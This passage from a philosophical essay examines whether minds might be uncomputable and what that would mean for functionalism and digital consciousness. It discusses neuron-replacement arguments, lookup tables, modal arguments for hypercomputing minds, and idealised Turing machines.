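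A record of the person's actual life now leaves out most of the neuron's possible responses. There are about 1.1 × 10¹² possible patterns, and in eighty years the neuron can respond to fewer than a quarter of them. If a friend had said something different one morning, other patterns would have arrived, and the record might contain no response to them. A chip that only replayed the record would lack part of the neuron's causal organisation, even if it never made a mistake.

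One could give the chip a complete table instead. More input lines would let the neuron respond to larger machines.

| Input lines | States of the machines described | Size of the complete table | Does anyone know all the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 137 gigabytes | Yes |
| 50 | 5 | 141 terabytes | Yes, since 2024 |
| 60 | 6 | 144 petabytes | No |

A large data centre could store even the last of these tables, but nobody could fill it in without settling unsolved cases such as Antihydra. A neuron with 7,000 inputs, each on or off, could receive about 10²¹⁰⁷ different patterns, and a table listing them all would be impossible even to store.

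Still, each of these tables is finite. A chip with the complete table would do exactly what the neuron does on every input the neuron could receive. Unlike replacing a whole brain with one enormous table, using a table for a single neuron leaves the network as it was, and Chalmers's argument requires only that each chip have the right local input–output function. That function could be uncomputable only if the neuron's response depended on a history of inputs with no limit on its length, and a neuron that lives for eighty years doesn't receive such a history.

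Copeland discusses this objection for machines in general. He accepts that a finite table can reproduce a machine with a limited number of states, but running the machine may be the only way to find the table's entries. He argues that the machine's design might still be best described by saying that, with unlimited resources, it would compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. This may well be the right way to describe the neuron, but it doesn't follow that a person's experiences depend on what the neuron would do with resources it will never have.

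Bishop doubts that even ordinary unused possibilities matter to experience. He imagines a robot looking at a red square. One by one, engineers replace the branching instructions in its program with instructions that allow only what the robot is about to do. What the robot actually does never changes. If the final version has no experiences, they must have faded or vanished as the engineers removed options the robot wasn't going to use. Campero and colleagues report a similar point from the philosopher Colin Klein, that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking brain activity that would have happened, not activity that wouldn't have happened anyway.

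A functionalist can reply that Joe's case is different. His organisation stays the same, so there is good reason to think he still makes judgements about what he sees. Each of Bishop's changes removes some of the organisation, and the final robot is more like a film of a robot. This reply leaves open when the experiences stop. Campero and colleagues also note that functionalists still have to explain how experience could depend on things that don't happen.

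A functionalist needs a hypercomputer only if a mind depends on what its parts would do over unlimited time or with unlimited inputs. If unused possibilities don't matter, a record of the neuron's actual firing is enough, and if they matter only within the limits of a human life, a finite table is enough. The gradual replacement argument doesn't support the idea that a mind depends on dispositions beyond those limits, because Joe's judgements would be the same without them.

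### Noise and uncomputable neurons

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that background noise makes uncomputability irrelevant. Copeland quotes the argument and disputes it. According to Chalmers, random fluctuations in the brain obscure any detail finer than a certain size, perhaps one part in 10¹⁰, so no process can reliably depend on finer details. A Turing machine that tracked the brain's state to one part in 10²⁰ would therefore do as well as the brain. On this view, a neuron that stored an uncomputable number as a voltage or a concentration could not keep following the number's digits.

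Copeland replies that Chalmers assumes a fixed limit on precision. Precision might always be finite but have no upper limit, because the noise might sometimes be weaker than ever before. For each level of noise, some Turing machine could simulate the brain. But there might be no step-by-step method of finding the right machine for each level, in which case no single Turing machine could simulate the brain as the noise changed.

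The reply is logically sound, but it works only if the noise weakens without limit. In any actual life there is a moment when the noise is weakest, and a simulation precise enough for that moment is precise enough for all the others. Copeland also appeals to a limited-precision version of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks that can still compute more than Turing machines, but noise of a fixed, realistic kind removes this advantage. Chalmers's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that brains contain uncomputable neurons that work with continuous quantities. It doesn't rule out neurons whose uncomputable behaviour has another source, such as uncomputable probabilities.

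### The cost for digital machines

A functionalist could still hold that the mind depends on an uncomputable organisation and that some hypercomputer could share it. This would save functionalism but give up the conclusion that made it important for AI, that a program on a digital computer could have a mind like ours. No such program could, however large the computer, and this would rule out all present AI systems that run on digital chips and any digital copy of a human brain.

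A functionalist could accept that a machine might be conscious if it had a special component that did what the brain's uncomputable part does. Digital chips wouldn't do this, even if the laws of nature were uncomputable and uncomputable things happened inside the transistors, because engineers design chips so that small physical differences don't affect the program. If human brains were hypercomputers, a chatbot might receive uncomputable input from its users, but its own organisation would remain computable, just as talking to someone on the telephone doesn't give a person the other speaker's organisation.

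Even a modest belief that minds are uncomputable should lower one's confidence that present systems are conscious. Chandaria and colleagues calculate illustrative probabilities that large language models are conscious, ranging from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 depending on the assumptions. If someone reached 0.8 by assuming that the mind is computable, a 10 per cent chance that it is uncomputable in a way that rules out digital machines would reduce the figure to 0.72.

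Campero and colleagues classify objections to digital consciousness by level and by degree of force. Level 1 objections concern which function a system computes, level 2 objections its algorithm, and level 3 objections its physical make-up. Degree 1 objections, the weakest, count against computational functionalism without directly ruling out digital consciousness. Degree 2 objections raise serious practical obstacles to digital consciousness, and degree 3 objections imply that it is impossible. Campero and colleagues place Penrose's argument and the argument from chaos at level 1, degree 3, and the claim that consciousness needs analogue processing at level 2, degree 3. They note that someone can accept computational functionalism and still deny that any digital machine could be conscious, and a functionalist who relies on hypercomputers is in much the same position.

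The objection that the mind is uncomputable fits level 1 only in part, because a hypercomputer could compute the right function and still have the wrong inner organisation, as the infinite lookup table does. The objection's degree depends on how much of the brain's potential behaviour matters. If a mind depends on what its parts would do with unlimited time and input, digital consciousness of that kind is impossible, and the objection belongs at degree 3. If only the possibilities within a human lifetime matter, a finite set of tables would be enough, and an ordinary computer with enough memory could use them. The objection would then belong at degree 2, though it would be no easier to overcome in practice, since nobody could store the tables for realistic neurons or find out what to write in them.

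## Whether conceivable machines tell us about physical minds

Nobody has built a hypercomputer or knows of a physical process that would make one work. But people can describe such machines without contradiction, and some philosophers think this is enough to draw conclusions about the mind. Bringsjord and Arkoudas start from a conceivable hypercomputing person and conclude that people really are more powerful than Turing machines. A functionalist could similarly try to argue from a conceivable hypercomputer with a brain's organisation that minds don't depend on what they are made of.

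### Kinds of possibility and conceivability

Something is logically possible if reasoning alone, however thorough, could never rule it out. It is naturally possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. It is metaphysically possible if reality could have been that way, perhaps under different laws. Chalmers suggests thinking of what is metaphysically possible as what God could have created, and gives the example of an object that travels faster than a billion metres per second. This is naturally impossible, because it is more than three times the speed of light, but God could presumably have made a world with a higher speed limit. An accelerating machine would need a world with no speed limit or with infinitely divisible matter.

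A statement is negatively conceivable if nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone. It is positively conceivable if somebody can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Chalmers also distinguishes what is conceivable at first sight from what is conceivable on ideal reflection, a judgment that no better reasoning could overturn. His examples in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* include a flying pig, which is conceivable at first sight and almost certainly on ideal reflection too.

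Goldbach's conjecture and its denial are both negatively conceivable at first sight, because nobody has proved either. But the truths of arithmetic could not have been otherwise, so one of the two is impossible. Positive conceivability is a better guide to what is possible. We can easily imagine a mathematician announcing that the conjecture is false without imagining that it is false, since she might be mistaken.

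A scenario can be easy to imagine and still contradict itself. Chalmers discusses a puzzle by José Benardete about infinitely many grim reapers. The first will kill a man at one o'clock if he is still alive, the second at half past twelve, the third at a quarter past, and so on. The man is alive at noon, and only a reaper can kill him. He can't survive to any moment after noon, because infinitely many reapers would already have had their turn. But no reaper can kill him, because an earlier one would already have done so. Each reaper is easy to imagine, yet they can't all exist together. Thomson's lamp is different because its instructions only leave the final state open, which is not a contradiction. Anyone who describes an infinite series of steps therefore has to check that the whole series is consistent as well as each step.

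Chalmers thinks that, on ideal reflection, positive conceivability almost certainly entails metaphysical possibility, and negative conceivability very likely does too. Saul Kripke's examples seem to count against this. Chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, so it is conceivable that it isn't, but if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that people who seem to conceive of water that isn't H₂O are misdescribing a real possibility, in which rivers contain some other clear liquid that isn't water.

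Some materialists raise a more serious objection. They can conceive of zombies, which are exact physical duplicates of people without consciousness, but they deny that zombies are possible. In their view, the physical facts guarantee consciousness even though no amount of reasoning would reveal the connection. Chalmers replies that there are no clear examples of such connections anywhere else, and that it would be odd to find them only here. His opponents can answer that consciousness is odd in other ways, and that the general case for materialism is a reason to accept the exception. The dispute is only about metaphysical possibility, since neither side thinks that conceiving of something shows that the laws of nature allow it.

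The halting problem also raises a question about ideal reflection. The 745-state Turing machine that halts only if set theory is inconsistent presumably runs for ever. If so, it is impossible for it to halt, but nobody can prove this from the axioms of set theory. Chalmers suggests that for any truth of arithmetic there could be a better reasoner who knew it, perhaps by checking all the whole numbers at once. A single reasoner who could settle every such question would be a hypercomputer. Chalmers may need only an endless series of ever better reasoners, but anyone who appeals to ideal reflection to show that a hypercomputing mind is possible should check that they have not already assumed one.

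### The modal argument

Bringsjord and Arkoudas agree with critics that the arguments of Gödel, Lucas and Penrose fail. In *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, they argue instead that since it is mathematically possible that human minds are hypercomputers, they are in fact hypercomputers. A reviewer of the paper reduced their reasoning to three statements.

1. It is mathematically impossible for a Turing machine to solve the halting problem.
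2. We can imagine a person performing infinitely many steps of an algorithm in a finite time. It is therefore mathematically possible, though perhaps not physically possible, for a person to solve the halting problem.
3. People's computational ability therefore exceeds that of Turing machines.

The reviewer added that it is certainly possible for a person to find this less than convincing.

The second statement is easier to defend. In a thought experiment, a woman simulates a Turing machine on paper, speeding up as an accelerating machine does, and then looks at the answer. Unlike the machine, she can carry on after the infinite series of steps, because nothing about being a person prevents it. The scenario also needs a rule that marks stay where she put them, and laws of nature very unlike ours. With those additions it seems consistent, so we can grant that it is metaphysically possible.

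It still doesn't follow that people can solve the halting problem. Someone who could have learned Finnish may not speak any. At most, people could have solved the halting problem if their brains and the laws of nature had been different, which is no reason to think they can solve it now.

A stricter version of the argument tries to avoid this difficulty by inferring what a person is from what they could do. If no Turing machine could solve the halting problem under any circumstances, and a person could under some, then a person is not a Turing machine. But the same reasoning would also show that a laptop is not a Turing machine.

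1. No Turing machine could solve the halting problem under any circumstances.
2. A laptop that performed each step in half the time of the one before, with an endless supply of memory, could solve it in two seconds. We can conceive of this laptop's doing so.
3. This laptop is therefore not a Turing machine.

In one sense the conclusion is true. A Turing machine is an abstract object with no weight or location, and the laptop weighs two kilograms. But when people call a laptop a Turing machine, they mean that it implements one, setting aside its limited memory. A laptop that implements one particular machine could have implemented a different one.

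The mistake is easier to see in chess. The rules forbid bishops from moving along a row. The piece of wood that serves as a bishop could have served as a rook and moved along rows, but that doesn't mean it isn't a bishop in the present game. Similarly, nothing can solve the halting problem while it is implementing an ordinary Turing machine in the ordinary way, but it doesn't follow that a thing that implements one today could never have done anything else.

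Computational functionalists hold that a brain implements a computation, not that a person is an abstract object, so the modal argument doesn't affect their view. It also doesn't affect the version of computationalism in *How minds can be computational systems* (Rapaport, 1998), which is that cognition is computable. Human cognition could be computable in the actual world even if a person in another possible world completed an infinite series of steps.

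A defender of the argument might reply that laptops and people differ, because a laptop's chips have a top speed and perhaps anything that ran infinitely fast would not be the same laptop. But neurons have a top speed too. The reply can succeed only if a person could exist without the limits of a brain, which materialists would deny.

Bringsjord and Arkoudas also conclude that minds are hypercomputers, but this doesn't follow from the stricter version. Something can fail to be a Turing machine without being a hypercomputer. A stomach, for example, isn't a Turing machine, and nobody thinks it solves the halting problem.

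In pure mathematics, people can sometimes argue from possibility to truth. If it is really possible that Goldbach's conjecture is true, then it is true, because a false statement of arithmetic could not have been true. But showing that it is possible is difficult, since failing to find a contradiction isn't enough. Bringsjord (2017), in *An Argument for P = NP*, offers a modal argument that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect that they can't, but nobody has proved it either way. Any modal argument that P = NP has to establish that this is possible, which may be as hard as proving it.

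The claim about minds has the opposite weakness. It may well be possible for a person to hypercompute, but whether people do is not a question of pure mathematics, so the answer could differ between possible worlds. Bringsjord (2017), in *Tolerating the Barcan Formula, and Refining Digital Physics*, a reply to his former co-author Arkoudas, discusses the Barcan formula, a disputed principle of modal logic. According to the formula, if there could have been something that solved the halting problem, then something that actually exists could have solved it. This concerns only what an existing thing could have done, so it doesn't show that people hypercompute.

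### Bringsjord's argument for dualism

Bringsjord later used hypercomputation to argue for substance dualism, the view that a person is a non-physical thing.

1. If persons are physical, they are their brains, perhaps together with other parts of the central nervous system.
2. Brains are information processors no more powerful than Turing machines, as most people in AI maintain.
3. Persons hypercompute.
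4. Persons are therefore not physical.

The reasoning is valid, and many materialists would accept the first two premises and conclude that persons don't hypercompute. Bringsjord thinks the argument is enough to make dualism perfectly rational, and is conclusive when combined with his other arguments for the third premise. But the modal argument shows at most that persons could hypercompute, and the busy beaver argument assumes that people can keep finding new values forever.

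One could weaken the third premise to the claim that persons could hypercompute. The second premise would then have to be strengthened to the claim that brains could not hypercompute under any laws of nature. But if we can imagine a person thinking infinitely fast, we can also imagine neurons firing infinitely fast.

Descartes argued in a similar way that he was not a physical thing because he could conceive of existing without a body. Chalmers, who also rejects materialism, doesn't think this argument works. It is conceivable that Descartes had no body, just as it is conceivable that water is not H₂O, but he may still have been an essentially physical thing. In that case, a being without a body would be somebody else. Similarly, an infinitely fast thinker with a particular woman's memories might be possible without being her.

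Dualism would be a problem for a functionalist who argues for conscious machines, though it would not refute functionalism outright. Putnam allowed that a body with a soul could have the organisation that matters. But if part of that organisation were in the soul, an engineer who copied the whole brain would leave that part out.

### The functionalist's mirror argument

A functionalist who worries that the brain does something uncomputable might try to use conceivability for the opposite purpose.

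1. We can conceive of a hypercomputer, made of something quite unlike a brain, that has exactly the organisation of a particular conscious brain.
2. Such a machine is therefore metaphysically possible.
3. Organisation suffices for consciousness.
4. A conscious machine made of something quite unlike a brain is therefore metaphysically possible.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise. Without it, the argument shows at most that a machine organised like a brain is possible, and Searle or Bishop could accept that while denying that the machine would feel anything. The hypercomputer does not support this premise. Its oracle would explain how the machine could have an uncomputable organisation, but not why that organisation should come with experiences.

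The functionalist could drop the third premise by conceiving of a conscious machine from the start, but then the machine would not need to be a hypercomputer. A conscious laptop, or even a conscious cloud, is no harder to conceive of, and if conceiving of one were enough, we would not need to know whether the brain is computable. The conscious cloud would also be a problem for functionalism, because it would have a mind without the organisation that is supposed to determine one.

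The same hypercomputer, with the same oracle and the same pattern of causes and effects but without any experiences, is just as easy to conceive of as the conscious one. If whatever is conceivable is possible, this unconscious machine is possible too, and it is a counterexample to the claim that organisation suffices for consciousness in every possible world. A functionalist who accepts that claim can't rely on conceivability to introduce the conscious machine and then reject it for the unconscious one.

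The functionalist could reply that the unconscious duplicate is conceivable only at first sight, like the grim reapers. But they would then have to find the hidden contradiction, and for that they would need an analysis of consciousness on which having the right organisation simply is being conscious. Such an analysis would establish the third premise without the hypercomputer.

Chalmers instead thinks that zombies are metaphysically possible, but that under the actual laws of nature the right organisation always brings experience with it. This version of functionalism is compatible with both duplicates, since the unconscious one would exist only in a world with different laws. For the same reason, conceiving of the conscious one is no evidence for this version of functionalism.

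### A conditional thesis

A functionalist may answer that none of this matters, because functionalism doesn't require any machine to exist. The thesis is that anything with the right organisation would have the mind that goes with it. Such a conditional claim can be true even if nothing meets the condition. For example, a solid gold cube one kilometre across would weigh about 19 billion tonnes, even if nobody ever makes one.

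This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the absence of hypercomputers refutes functionalism. Functionalism could still be true even if brains were uncomputable and nothing else could share their organisation. But we believe the claim about the cube because people have weighed smaller pieces of gold. Functionalists also need evidence, and the best-known argument for the thesis is the one in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons.

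If the replacement chips had to be hypercomputers, and the laws of nature ruled such chips out, that argument would become weaker. The replacement would then take place in a world with different physical laws. Chalmers's principle is about which experiences go with which organisation under our laws, and a world with different physics might also have different laws connecting organisation with experience. Even if the person's experiences would not fade in that world, we would have little reason to draw conclusions about this one. The functionalist could stipulate that the connecting laws stay the same. But if those laws depended on the material of the neurons, the experiences might fade after all, and the argument was supposed to rule that out. (The difficulty doesn't arise if a chip with a finite record or table would be enough, as it probably would be for a mind that lasts eighty years.)

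A conceivable hypercomputer therefore supports only the weakest version of substrate independence, metaphysical possibility, and only if organisation suffices for consciousness and conceivability is a reliable guide to possibility. The two stronger versions depend on facts about physics and engineering.

Conceivable machines are more useful for refuting claims about what must be true. One consistent description of an uncomputable mechanism, such as Copeland's device for comparing electric charges, is enough to refute the claim that every possible mechanism is Turing-computable, but it isn't evidence that minds are uncomputable.

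### Steinhart's superminds

The philosopher Eric Steinhart has probably made the fullest use of merely possible machines. In *Supermachines and Superminds* (2003), he asks what kinds of mind there could be if the computational theory of mind is right. He answers that the possible minds form an endless hierarchy, which he compares to the old picture of a chain of being running from plants through people and angels to God.

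Finite state machines are at the bottom. One of Steinhart's examples is a ten-cent drinks machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to say "thanks" or "enjoy". He argues that people belong at this level too. A cell takes in and gives off finitely many molecules at any moment. Its molecules fit together like keys and locks, and although a key can sit in a lock at infinitely many angles, it either opens the lock or doesn't. Steinhart concludes that each cell, and any organism built from finitely many cells, has finitely many relevant states. The argument assumes that differences finer than whether molecules fit together don't matter, which defenders of analogue brains would dispute.

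Turing machines, which have infinite memory, come next. "Supermachines" rank above them; they perform infinitely many operations and include accelerating Turing machines. Steinhart orders the levels the way mathematicians order sets, with no highest level. Each level contains every combination of the things on the levels below it, and every endless series of levels has another level above it.

Some supermachines would have "superminds", which, unlike finite minds, could think in infinitely long sentences. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, a supermind could have a single thought that listed, for every even number above two, two primes that add up to it. Superminds would also perceive all the detail of a fractal, a shape with structure at every scale, and they would have infinitely complex bodies and social lives based on infinitely long games. Steinhart also speculates about "Absolute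 Minds", which are so powerful that no more powerful minds are possible, and relates them to various ideas of God.

In *Logically Possible Machines*, Steinhart calls computing beyond Turing machines "surely physically possible". He means that it happens in some possible universe with space, time and causes, not that the actual laws of nature allow it. An infinitely divisible Newtonian universe would count. In Chalmers's terms, this is a claim about metaphysical possibility. Steinhart doesn't conclude that any of the machines he discusses are real, and he doubts that our universe contains supermachines.

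Steinhart also uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea that what a thing could have done depends on its counterparts, the things that resemble it in other possible worlds. He holds that finite computers have infinite counterparts. This fits the laptop example, since a laptop may have a counterpart that solves the halting problem. A person may have one too, but neither the laptop nor the person solves it in the actual world.

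The whole hierarchy rests on two assumptions that many people would reject. The first is that physical things are mathematical objects. Steinhart identifies a point in space and time with a list of numbers, and a physical object with a set of such points and their properties. On this view, any consistently described machine exists among the sets. But if a set of numbers only describes a machine, the set doesn't have a mind. The second assumption is that a machine that carries out the right algorithm is a mind, which is a computational version of the third premise in the mirror argument. Steinhart presents his conclusions as conditional on this second assumption.

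### Turing machines are idealised too

A defender of hypercomputers can object that Turing machines are only conceivable too, since they have endless tapes and every real computer has limited memory. If functionalists may argue from Turing machines, it seems unfair to forbid them to argue from hypercomputers.

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which helps to answer this objection. An approximation is an inexact description of a system. An idealisation is another system, real or fictitious, whose properties also describe the original inexactly. An engineer who ignores air resistance when calculating the fall of a hammer is using an approximation. If she talks about a second hammer that falls in a vacuum, she is using an idealisation.

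This matters when people imagine making a system larger without end. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, and that chance approaches zero as the number of tickets grows. Under the usual rules of probability, though, a fair lottery can't have infinitely many numbered tickets. Each ticket would have no chance of winning, so the chances would add up to zero, although some ticket has to win. Treating each ticket as having almost no chance is still a good approximation for any large finite lottery. Norton argues that some familiar infinite systems in physics have similar trouble, and that physicists should treat them as approximations. Norton adds that people often mistake a claim about arbitrarily large finite systems for a claim about an infinite one.

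Functionalists can treat Turing machines in this way without losing anything. A run that halts uses only finitely many squares of tape, so a computer with enough memory can match it step by step. With more memory, the computer can match longer runs using the same program, and if its memory runs out, it can report that it has failed. Functionalists can therefore drop the endless tape and say that for every run that halts, including a brain simulation that covers a lifetime, some finite computer could carry it out.

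A finite version of a machine that solves the halting problem would run a given Turing machine for some number of steps, *k*, and answer "never halts" if it had not halted. If *k* is 107, the answers are right for every two-symbol machine with four states that starts on a blank tape, but the device wrongly answers "never halts" for a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Raising *k* to that number corrects all the answers about five-state machines but leaves infinitely many wrong answers about larger ones. However large *k* is, the device is an ordinary computer, and its output does not show which answers are wrong.

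Any particular answer from these devices becomes right once *k* is large enough and then stays right, so a defender might say that they approach a hypercomputer just as laptops approach a Turing machine. But an engineer can extend a laptop by adding memory without changing its program. To extend one of these devices so that it is right about every machine of the next size, she has to know how many steps are enough, and no Turing machine can compute that number for every size. The uncomputable task is therefore choosing the next device, which no device in the series does.

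Other designs for hypercomputers have the same problem. A neural network can compute more than a Turing machine only if its weights have infinitely many digits, an accelerating machine only if it completes infinitely many steps, and a computer orbiting a black hole only if it can run for an infinite time.

Describing a brain as a Turing machine is more reasonable than describing it as a hypercomputer, though neither description is exact. Engineers and neuroscientists can use the Turing machine description to work out what a finite simulation would need. The hypercomputer description would be useful only if the brain had some feature that was actually infinite, or depended on an uncomputable quantity with unlimited precision, and philosophers can't discover such a feature by conceiving of it.
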